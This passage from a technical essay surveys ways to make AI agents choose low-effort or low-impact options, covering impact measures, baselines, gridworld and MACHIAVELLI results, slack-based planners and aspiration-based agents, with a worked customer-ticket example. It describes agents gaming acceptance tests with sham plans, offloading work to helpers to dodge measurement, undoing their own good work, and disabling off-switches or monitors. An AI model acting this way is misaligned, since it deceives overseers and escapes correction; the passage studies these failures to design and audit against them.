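However, as the number of samples grew towards ten, the single shortest chain fell behind a majority vote among all the answers for three of the four models. A vote among the three shortest chains did better than the full majority vote at every level of compute. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer thinking, up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones. Shortness is therefore a good sign only when comparing chains for the same question, and a fixed length limit for all questions would hurt the hard ones most.

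Training on short chains goes further, because it changes what the model writes. Hassid and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest of ten chains for each of 1,000 questions. It averaged 57.9% on the mathematics problems, compared with 56.3% for the same model trained on random chains, and used 5.8% fewer tokens than that model. Both gains are modest, and accuracy was slightly lower on one of the three problem sets.

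*ShorterBetter* applies the least-effort rule in full, with correctness as the acceptance test and tokens as the measure of effort. It samples several responses to a question, defines the best length as that of the shortest correct one, and uses reinforcement learning to steer the model towards that length.

If the test checks only the final answer, a lucky guess can pass, and a guess is very short. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options. It guesses in one response out of ten and is right a quarter of the time when it does. In the rest, it reasons at length and is right 60% of the time. A correct response picked at random is a guess 4% of the time, but the shortest correct response is a guess 18% of the time among eight samples and 80% of the time among 64. The more responses a developer samples to find concise reasoning, the more likely they are to select a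 guess.

Several training methods limit the pressure towards short answers. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025) builds on the Kimi developers' method of making length part of the reward. The paper applies the length reward only to correct answers, ignores differences in length within a tolerance band, and uses the reward only while accuracy is stable. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a penalty that is weaker on long responses, so that the model can reason at length on hard questions, and another that adjusts its strength to the model's current accuracy. The tolerance band is useful well beyond language models, because an agent has no reason to look for the most extreme option within it.

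Shortening a model's reasoning can affect how well people can follow it, as well as its accuracy. People sometimes read the reasoning to check how the model reached an answer, but Hassid and colleagues measured only accuracy, tokens and time. Shortening can make a chain clearer by removing false starts, but it can also remove steps that a reviewer needs. A developer who relies on such review should give reviewers long and short chains for the same questions, some with planted errors, and compare how many errors they find in each.

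### When to use the rule, and how to audit it

Least effort is a sensible rule when the easiest way to pass the test is to do the job. A sound proof checker nearly meets this condition, since the shortest proof it accepts is still a proof of the statement. The rule also suits a short list of plans that people have already reviewed and timed. If a manager has removed D and E from the ticket list, the agent can safely take C to save its own time, or B to save everyone's time. The rule is a poor choice when the test measures a proxy, when the agent invents its own plans, or when it can call on helpers whose effort nobody measures.

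An auditor can start by estimating the least effort the task could plausibly take. If reading 100 tickets takes at least ten minutes, a plan that finishes in one or two minutes can't have involved reading them all. A large gap between the lowest-effort plan and the next is another warning sign. Under Test 2, those plans take two minutes and 30 minutes, so the auditor should find out what the two-minute plan leaves out.

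She should then recompute past choices with a wider measure of effort that includes staff time, other software, purchases and later work. If the choice often changes, as it does from E to B in the ticket example, the agent has been moving work to other people instead of saving it. The company's bills and system records are better evidence than the agent's report, because they also cover helpers the agent didn't mention.

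One direct test for delegation is to run the agent twice in a sandbox, offering it a helper each time. The helper's time doesn't count toward the agent's measured effort in the first run, but counts in full in the second. An agent that uses the helper only in the first run is exploiting the gap in the measure. It will probably do the same with any real service that the measure misses.

Re-measuring two samples works for effort estimates as well as for the acceptance test. If the plans the agent carried out overrun their estimates by more than a random sample of accepted plans run in the sandbox, the rule is favouring plans whose effort was underestimated.

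Finally, she can vary the number of proposals while keeping the test and the generator fixed. If the share of sound results falls as the agent compares 10, 100 and then 1,000 accepted plans, the agent is using the extra search to find lower-effort ways to pass the test. The company can then limit the number of proposals, but this only slows the problem, so it should also inspect the lowest-effort plans to find the requirement missing from the test.

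## Choosing the option with the least impact

A plan can take very little work and still change a great deal, as the refund plan does. If the impact measure R(x) gives the size of the change that option x makes relative to a stated baseline, the least-impact rule is

minimize R(x), subject to u(x) ≥ t.

Vaniver wrote almost the same formula in the comments on *Defining a limited satisficer*, with a combined measure of effort and harm to others in place of R. Vaniver's example was an agent that keeps a room at the right level of light. Adjusting the curtains comes early in its order of proposals, launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and destroying the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly never reach it. To save computation, Vaniver would have the agent go through proposals in only roughly ascending order of this measure and stop at the first acceptable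 one.

The reference entry *Low impact* illustrates the aim with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible.

In the ticket example, Test 2 accepts A (94), B (70), C (91) and E (198), where the number is the option's impact, counted as messages sent plus account changes. The agent therefore chooses B. Like the least-effort rule, this rule picks the option at the extreme of its secondary criterion, but here that option is a good plan.

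### A required level of success or a price on impact

Much of the research on impact measures uses a different form, in which the agent maximizes u(x) − μR(x) and the weight μ sets the price of impact. This agent doesn't have to achieve anything. If doing nothing scores zero, the weight decides what happens to the tickets:

| Weight μ (confirmations per unit of impact) | What the agent does |
|---|---|
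| Below 0.016 | E (refund everyone) |
| 0.016 to 1.33 | B (merge duplicates and answer) |
| Above 1.33 | Nothing |

E has two more confirmations than B but 128 more units of impact, so B scores higher once μ exceeds 2/128. B's score falls to zero at μ = 93/70, and no other plan has a higher score at that value.

The constrained form has a threshold in place of a weight:

| Confirmations required | Plan with the least impact | Impact |
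|---|---|---|
| 1 to 48 | F (answer half) | 50 |
| 49 to 93 | B (merge duplicates and answer) | 70 |
| 94 or 95 | E (refund everyone) | 198 |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 95 leaves only E, so the impact rises from 70 to 198. As under the least-effort rule, if no milder option is acceptable, the agent will act however large the impact, unless the acceptance test also limits impact. A reader of Armstrong's post similarly argued that a satisficer may do little while success is easy, but will use everything it has if another agent makes the threshold hard to reach.

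If an option maximizes u − μR for some positive μ, no option with at least as much success has less impact, so the constrained form would also choose it, or one tied with it, at a suitable threshold. The reverse isn't true, because the constrained form chooses F at a threshold of 48, but F doesn't maximize u − μR for any positive μ.

Most designers will find the threshold easier to set than the weight. A company can say how many customers should end up with a solution, but it has little idea how many solutions would justify sending one message. Like an effort penalty, the weight has the advantage of making the agent give up by default when every useful plan has too much impact.

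A third possibility is to constrain impact and maximize success. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) objected that an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. They preferred a weighted penalty, which can be small enough to allow the omelette but large enough to make the agent walk around a vase. The least-impact rule gets the same result without a weight. The agent must make an omelette to meet the threshold, so it breaks the eggs it needs and leaves the vase alone.

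### When solving the problem counts as impact

Under Test 1, the least-impact rule picks D, the sham, because its impact is zero. Solving customers' problems is a change, so if the measure counts all changes alike, the rule will always favour a plan that only appears to solve them.

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective, so the intended effect doesn't count as one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, similarly described low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task and found it hard to formalize.

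The company could try exempting one message per ticket. The impact of A, B, C and D then falls to zero, while E's falls from 198 to 99, because its 99 messages are exempt but its 99 refunds still count. Under Test 1, A, B, C and D now tie, and the sham is still among them. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer D, but it still has no reason to reject it.

The measure rejects D only if it counts missing solutions as well as unwanted changes. Suppose the baseline is a state in which all 100 customers have confirmed a solution and nobody has received an unrequested refund. B then differs from the baseline by 7, A by 8, C by 10, D by 100 and E by 104, so the agent picks B under either test. But calculating this measure requires the number of confirmed solutions, and a company that has this number can simply use Test 2.

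### Comparing the worlds with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed measuring an AI's impact against a world in which nobody ever turned it on. They imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI estimates what the world will be like if the signal arrives and if it doesn't, and its penalty grows with the difference. The AI's goal has an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach, but the penalty has none, so the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

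Every action changes the position of some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore unimportant differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all these facts belong to the same cell. The penalty is then the largest change in the probability of any cell:

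R = max over cells w of |P(w given X) − P(w given not-X)|.

The idea is that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing some of these facts, even if none of them matters in itself. Working with probabilities also means that accidents nobody could predict don't count as impact. For example, if the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this swings a close election, the result doesn't count because the AI couldn't have foreseen it.

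Taking the maximum can understate a change that is spread over very many cells. Suppose there are a billion cells, all equally likely without the AI, and the AI rules out half of them and doubles the probability of the others. Each cell's probability changes by one in a billion, so R is only one in a billion. Adding up the sizes of these changes and halving the total gives ½, which reflects the AI's effect much better. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum as only one option and thought softer versions could work too.

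They also proposed two measures that don't rely on cells. The first is how much it matters to a wide range of utility functions whether the AI was on, compared with other facts about the world. The second is how much data from perhaps 50 years in the future an ideal observer would need to detect that the AI had been on. A tiny sample would be enough to detect an AI that had remade the planet. As printed, the formula for the second measure gives a larger number when the AI is harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse it before subtracting it as a penalty.

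Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find a safe value of μ by starting high and lowering it until the AI did something useful. The AI might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous on the next. The ticket example has a wide range of safe values only because B exists. If the refund plan were the only one that gave customers anything, the agent would do nothing until μ fell to 0.48 and then refund everyone. Even a harmless success could count as a large impact if news of it affected economic policy or the future of AI.

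Their main repair was to leave the effect people want from the AI out of the measure of its impact. If the only intended effect is a message, the AI's designers can compare worlds where the AI produced the message with worlds where there was no AI and another source, such as a random generator, produced the same message. Everything the AI does apart from the message then counts as impact. The message itself doesn't count, so it can still be dangerous.

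Designers can exempt a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, or a random process picks one if the AI is off. People make an announcement if the chosen stock outperforms all the others. The AI then has to keep the world close to one in which a lucky random pick led to the same announcement. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, so the successful world isn't very strange, and the AI only makes it more likely.

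This repair depends on how success usually comes about without the agent. Suppose someone rolls a die to choose among the six plans when the ticket agent is off, and the company exempts the result "at least 95 customers confirmed a solution". Only plan E produces that result, so every comparison world contains the refunds, and the measure counts them as no impact.

According to *Low impact*, critics mostly shot down Armstrong's early suggestions, though the entry still considers them progress.

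### Measuring lost options

Later researchers looked for measures that an agent could compute in a small simulated world. Krakovna and colleagues based theirs on reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another. Getting from x to y has a reachability of 1 if the agent is already there, a little less for each step it needs, and 0 if it can't get there at all. Relative reachability compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′:

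d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(r(s′, y) − r(s, y), 0).

The agent measures how much harder every possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then takes the average. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes the two cases, but it adds much less for later vases than for the first. Suppose the agent can break vases but can't mend them, and we ignore everything else in the room and the number of steps. Each broken vase halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach, so breaking k vases has an impact of 1 − 1/2^k. The first vase adds 0.5 and the eleventh adds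 less than 0.0005.

Under a weighted penalty, almost any gain would outweigh the loss of the eleventh vase. An agent following the least-impact rule considers only how the options rank by impact, so it would still spare that vase if its estimates were accurate enough to register the difference. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

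Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact using goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do if it switched to that goal after taking an action, and how well if it switched after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences between these estimates and divides by the sum of the estimates for doing nothing. It then multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts it from the reward for the main task.

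Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals, and after some action it could score 7, 6 and 5. The absolute differences are 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by 20, the total score after doing nothing, gives 0.2. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.13.

The agent is penalized for the change even though the third goal became easier. Turner and colleagues wanted to penalize increases as well as decreases because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalizing increases also gives the agent less freedom to make changes people would welcome.

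### The baseline, and undoing the benefit

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can make a careful agent do strange things.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may interfere with changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. A ticket agent with this baseline might reopen tickets that staff closed while it was working.

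The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Measuring impact against it gives the agent no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another of their examples, a vase on a belt is about to fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

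The ticket agent could do the same by unlocking customers' accounts, waiting for 90 confirmations and then locking the accounts again. The accounts would then match the baseline, and Test 2 would already have recorded a success. The company could prevent this particular trick by counting confirmations a week later.

With a stepwise baseline, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It is penalized only once for saving the vase, at the same time as it receives the reward, and gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards. But it also has no reason to clean up after itself. If the ticket agent opened temporary access to customers' records, closing it would count as another change. A designer who wants the agent to clean up should make cleanup part of the acceptance test.

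The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules refunds for midnight, no account changes at the time of scheduling, and by midnight the refunds would happen even if the agent did nothing more. To catch such effects, the agent can simulate what follows the action and what follows doing nothing, and compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later times.

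Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues described a car on a winding road that will crash if its driver does nothing. If impact is measured against that crash, spilling coffee on the seats counts as no impact. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to define such a baseline for each kind of task.

### What the experiments found

The first experiments, in 2018 and 2019, took place in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with different baselines and measures, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. In the sushi world, the score fell from 0.8 without a penalty to 0 with relative reachability and the starting state as baseline. In the vase world, it fell from 0.98 without a penalty to 0 with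 the inaction baseline and the version of relative reachability that also counts delays. In a third world, where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, relative reachability raised the score from 0 to nearly 1. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in all three worlds.

These scores are best cases because, for each world, the researchers tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that performed best on a measure hidden from the agent. A designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance can't choose the weight that way.

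Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. In three of them, the agent had to reach its goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. In the other two, it had to avoid putting a rescued vase back on a belt or stopping a pallet that was already moving.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
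|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Attainable utility, counting decreases only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
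| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted increases. The full method had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect.

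The auxiliary goals were random, so they contained no information about crates or people, yet as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the abilities to pursue different goals increase and decrease together. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal, because ending it made every auxiliary goal unattainable, and the penalty for this exceeded the reward of 1.

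The off-switch test also shows a danger of the constrained form. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The penalized agent passes by letting people shut it down and leaving the task unfinished. An agent that minimizes impact subject to reaching the goal would disable the switch. A limit on impact would stop it only if the measure rated disabling the switch as high-impact.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled the method to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The method needed only one random auxiliary goal, with a modest loss of efficiency. In a later note on the post of the same name, Turner rejected the common idea that reward "incentivizes" a trained system, and compared reward to a setting that controls how strongly each example changes the system.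 A planner that computes the penalty will minimize it, but a network trained with the penalty may learn habits that only resemble minimizing impact.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a related penalty on language-model agents. Several smaller models score each possible action and a cautious baseline action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores, and the agent maximizes its own score minus λ times this penalty. After each step, λ rises if the action did harm and falls if it did not, so that the rate of harm approaches a chosen target.

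They ran the system on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main agent and also judged which actions violated ethical rules. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Setting | Rate of violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
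| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. The rewards varied by 7 to 13 points, so the small difference between the highest rewards means little. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. This baseline is much more helpful than doing nothing, but it requires something that can recognize violations.

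Overman and Bayati also proved that if every action except the baseline has a positive penalty, the agent always takes the baseline action once λ exceeds a certain threshold. This threshold is the largest ratio of extra score to penalty among the available actions. In the ticket example, it is B's ratio of 93/70, or about 1.33, so the agent does nothing when λ is higher than that. Overman and Bayati warned that their method controls long-run rates and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

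### Fewer side effects within an allowed loss

The least-impact rule needs a threshold, which can be set relative to the best result the agent could achieve. The planner in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) first finds V, the best expected reward for the main task. The designer allows a loss of up to δ, called the slack, and the planner then minimizes side effects among the policies whose expected reward is at least the threshold, t = V − δ.

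Their longer paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), shows how to find the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The planner solves the task normally, then forbids every action that causes a side effect and solves it again. The slack is the difference between the two results. For the tickets, the best plan gets 95 confirmations. If the company forbids refunds, the best plan gets 93, so the agent needs a slack of 2 to choose B. With less, it would have to choose E.

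If every way of doing the task has side effects, the second problem has no solution and the method returns an infinite slack. People then have to decide how much loss they will accept, and they should choose carefully because the planner will use all its slack for even a tiny reduction in side effects. With a slack of 47, the ticket agent would answer only half the tickets, giving up 45 confirmations to avoid 20 messages.

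Over many steps, the planner divides the slack δ into an allowance of (1 − γ)δ per action, where γ is the discount factor for each step of delay. If the agent loses at most this much at every step, the discounted losses add up to no more than δ. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 10, the allowance is 0.5. The planner therefore rejects an action that loses 3, even if the agent would lose nothing on any other step and stay well within the total slack.

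Saisubramanian and colleagues assumed that the agent doesn't know its side effects at first and has to learn them from feedback. In one simulation, it pushed a box across a 15-by-15 grid that included surfaces it could damage. In another, it drove through puddles and could splash pedestrians. Five layouts of each grid gave the following picture:

- Asking about 500 random actions greatly reduced side effects, whether people gave exact penalties or just disapproved of every harmful action.
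- When people disapproved only of severe side effects, the agent didn't learn about the mild ones.
- Corrections during a run needed few examples, but someone had to watch the agent constantly.
- Demonstrations didn't always help, because they contained no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

The approach covers only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as a dirty rug. It is not suited to an agent that might disable its off-switch. The learning part also assumes that side effects appear immediately after an action.

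Similar methods exist in other areas. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) presents a robot motion planner that first maximizes clearance from obstacles and then shortens the path. Infinitely many paths through the widest passage have the same clearance, so the planner can still choose among them by length. With ten seconds of planning, it found paths close to the shortest of these, while an ordinary planner's paths varied widely in length. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent on the first objective, then more slowly on the second while limiting the loss on the first.

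*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common problem with slack. In one maze, turning left or right at a certain square made no difference to the second objective, but the slack still allowed the turn that was worse for the main task. The paper tried to fix this by setting a threshold for the second objective too and then returning to the first, but the two thresholds interacted in complicated ways, and it calls the attempt half-failed. With a short list of finished plans, the agent can more simply choose the highest-scoring plan among those tied for least impact.

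### Impact through other agents

Delegation is a loophole here, as it was for effort, because the measure counts only the ticket agent's own messages and account changes. Handing the customers to a second agent counts as one message, so under Test 2 that plan ranks ahead of B, which scores 70, even if the second agent refunds everyone.

The measure should therefore compare states of the world, regardless of who changes them. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison does this in principle, since a world in which a helper has refunded everyone differs from one in which nobody turned the agent on. But the agent must be able to predict what the helper will do, and it will underestimate the impact of a helper it understands poorly.

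Reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can still do, so they can miss effects on others. An agent could take resources from customers and leave its own abilities almost unchanged. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue for counting effects on others explicitly, and they tested a formulation of this kind in gridworlds. A designer who follows their advice has to decide which others to count and which of those others' abilities matter.

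Agents that each have a small impact can have a large one together. Ten thousand copies of the ticket agent that each issue one $20 refund give away $200,000. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the slack approach to side effects that several agents cause jointly. The agents learn from human feedback and coordinate within the slack allowed on their tasks. In two simulated domains, they avoided side effects better than agents that didn't collaborate.

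Armstrong and Levinstein tried to use joint impact deliberately. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if someone supplies both coordinates of the target. One AI, Alice, computes the first coordinate and considers only worlds where the other AI, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so Alice's output has little impact. Bob computes the second coordinate and considers only worlds where Alice is off. Since both are actually on, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

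This works only while neither AI can observe the other. If a robot that cares only about worlds without Bob meets Bob, it may behave unpredictably. Having low impact when Bob is off also doesn't ensure safety when he is on. For example, a plan to do nothing if Bob is off and start a nuclear war if he is on has no impact in the worlds Alice cares about. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to rule out such plans.

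### Effects the measure omits

The rule gives the agent a reason to prefer actions whose impact the measure doesn't count. The ticket measure counts a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund as one change each. An agent could also post a single notice promising a full refund to anyone who asks. If 95 customers confirm that this solves their problem, the plan passes Test 2, and its measured impact is only 1 until customers start claiming their refunds.

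Random auxiliary goals may catch some effects that nobody thought to list, since losing money makes many goals harder to achieve. They are less likely to catch a rude answer or a breach of privacy, because these hardly change what the agent can do later. Adding more measures helps, but the designer then has to weight them or set a separate limit for each.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also considered changing the environment instead of the agent. A person studies samples of the agent's behaviour and makes small changes to the environment that reduce the damage without hindering the task. This can remove side effects that the agent couldn't have avoided. In the ticket example, the company could make its payment system reject any refund that a person hasn't approved, whatever the agent's impact measure includes.

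An auditor can first list the least impact available at each threshold, as in the table of required confirmations above. A sudden jump, such as the one from 70 to 198, means that the last gain in success is very disruptive, so the threshold should usually stay below the jump. As with effort, she can then recompute past choices with a broader measure of impact, which should include money and the actions of helpers.

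The gridworld tests also adapt well to a sandbox copy of the ticket system. She can have a simulated colleague close tickets while the agent works, and check whether the agent reopens them. She can check whether the fixes are still in place in the customers' accounts a week after the confirmations. She can also make the threshold reachable only through a forbidden action, such as switching off a monitor, and check that the agent reports failure.

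## Combining filters with a random draw

If an agent ranks acceptable options by effort or impact and picks the lowest, it is more likely to choose one that exploits a loophole or whose effort or impact has been underestimated. A designer can instead set a limit on the same measure. The agent then discards every acceptable option above the limit and draws at random from the rest.

In the ticket example, an impact limit of 100 removes E, the refunds, which has an impact of 198. Under Test 2, the agent then draws from A (94), B (70) and C (91), so it always carries out an honest plan. Under Test 1, the limit doesn't correct the test's mistake of accepting D, the sham, because D has zero impact. The probability that the agent picks D rises from 1/5 to 1/4, because removing E leaves four options instead of five.

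The company could add a lower limit on impact, since answering 100 customers requires sending messages. Requiring an impact between 50 and 100 would remove D, but the generator could still propose a sham that sends 70 empty form letters, and that sham would pass.

If the agent draws uniformly from the options that pass the filter, each outcome's chance still depends on how the list splits options, so drawing from a base distribution is usually safer. With the generator that imitates staff, Test 2 and the limit together give A a 50% chance and B and C 25% each. Under Test 1, D has only a 1.2% chance.

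### A strict minimum, a limit or a soft preference

Instead of a limit, the agent can use a soft preference, which gives options with lower scores a higher probability. The formula is the one Khalaf and colleagues used to soften best-of-n, with the sign reversed, so the probability of option x is proportional to

e^(−βg(x)),

where g is the secondary criterion and β is the strength of the preference. Raising β from 0 moves the agent from a uniform draw towards the strict minimum.

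With impact as the criterion and β = 0.01, the four plans that pass Test 2 have weights of 0.391 (A), 0.497 (B), 0.403 (C) and 0.138 (E). Dividing each weight by their total, 1.428, gives probabilities of 27%, 35%, 28% and 10%. The table compares this with other rules.

| Selection rule | Chance of an honest plan, Test 2 | Chance of an honest plan, Test 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw (β = 0) | 75% | 60% |
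| Soft preference, β = 0.01 | 90% | 53% |
| Soft preference, β = 0.05 | 99.9% | 5% |
| Strict minimum | 100% | 0% |
| Limit of 100, then a uniform draw | 100% | 75% |

A stronger preference for low impact helps under the good test but hurts under the bad one, Test 1, because the sham plan has the least impact there. The limit does at least as well as the others in both columns.

The same difference appears when loopholes are rare. Suppose 1% of the accepted plans exploit a gap in the impact measure and score 0, while the rest do not and score 90. With a limit of 100, the agent draws a loophole 1% of the time. With a soft preference, it does so 2.4% of the time at β = 0.01 and 48% at β = 0.05. Under the strict minimum, it picks a loophole whenever the list contains one.

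Under a soft preference, no option becomes more than e^(βr) times as likely as under a uniform draw, where r is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. This limit holds however long the list is, and the strict minimum has no such limit. A designer can therefore choose β by setting the largest acceptable factor. For a factor of 10 and the range of 128 under Test 2, β is ln(10)/128, or about 0.018.

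For any given ceiling on how much more likely a plan can become than under a uniform draw, though, a limit lowers average impact more than a soft preference does. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) arrives at the same cut-off rule as Taylor's proof about quantilizers. If low impact is the score, that rule amounts to a limit followed by a random draw. In the ticket example, the limit makes each honest plan 1.33 times as likely as under a uniform draw and lowers the average impact from 113 to 85. The soft preference with β = 0.01 makes B 1.39 times as likely but lowers the average only to 95.

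With a limit of 100, a plan with an estimated impact of 99 passes and one with 101 fails, although the estimates may be off by more than that difference. The agent is also indifferent between plans with impacts of 99 and 0. A designer concerned about this can use the limit to exclude intolerable plans and add a weak preference for lower impact among the rest. With the same limit and β = 0.01, the agent picks B 39% of the time, C 31% and A 30%.

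### Agents that aim for a target

Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize. These agents receive a target, which the team calls an aspiration, instead of a score to maximize. For example, an agent managing the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Unlike a threshold, a target range has an upper limit, which can exclude the maximum.

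The post *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives the simplest version, in which the agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a single number. The agent needs a model of its world that predicts how likely each result of each action is. From this it computes the lowest and highest expected total that it could still obtain from every situation and after every action. It then repeats five steps:

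1. Give each available action its own target. This is the current target if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the new situation.
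5. Set the new target at the same relative position in the new situation's range as the action's target had in the action's range.

In the post's example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The expected number of apples therefore ranges from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, and is 0 if it stays at home.

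Suppose the robot picks staying at home and walking in step 2. Their targets are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it picks the bus instead, it doesn't need to choose randomly between actions, because 2.5 is already within the bus's range, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. It reaches the market two times in three, so the average is again 2.5.

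The post proves that the expected total equals the target if the model is correct and the target lies within the initial range. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. Step 3 preserves the average when the agent chooses, and step 5 preserves it when the world responds.

This guarantees performance but not safety. An agent could also hit any feasible target by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then maximizing or minimizing throughout. According to the post, an agent that used this method to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

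The ticket example has the same problem. If the company wants 92 confirmations on average, all of these choices meet the target:

| Choice | Average confirmations |
|---|---|
| A every time | 92 |
| B with probability 2/3, otherwise C | 92 |
| E (refunds) with probability 2/5, otherwise C | 92 |
| E with probability 96.8%, otherwise D (the sham) | 92 |

The agent's safety depends on which two actions it chooses in step 2, and the algorithm leaves that choice open. *Aspiration based Q learning* describes an earlier version that learns from experience. In that version, if no action meets the target exactly, the agent mixes the nearest one above it with the nearest one below. For a target of 92.5 it would mix A and B equally, which is fine, but for 94 it would mix B with the refunds.

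The basic algorithm can also become extreme partway through a task. If step 1 moves an action's target to the end of its range and the agent takes that action, the agent behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. This happens to the robot when it walks to the market and can only buy the minimum. The agent could instead rescale the target for each action, but then its results vary more. In the post's example, an agent that should buy one apple over two days ends up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples a quarter of the time. Finding the ranges also requires the agent to work out what a maximizer would do, so the software contains the maximizing plan. The post suggests calculating the ranges from two less extreme plans instead.

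### Several targets and room for safety criteria

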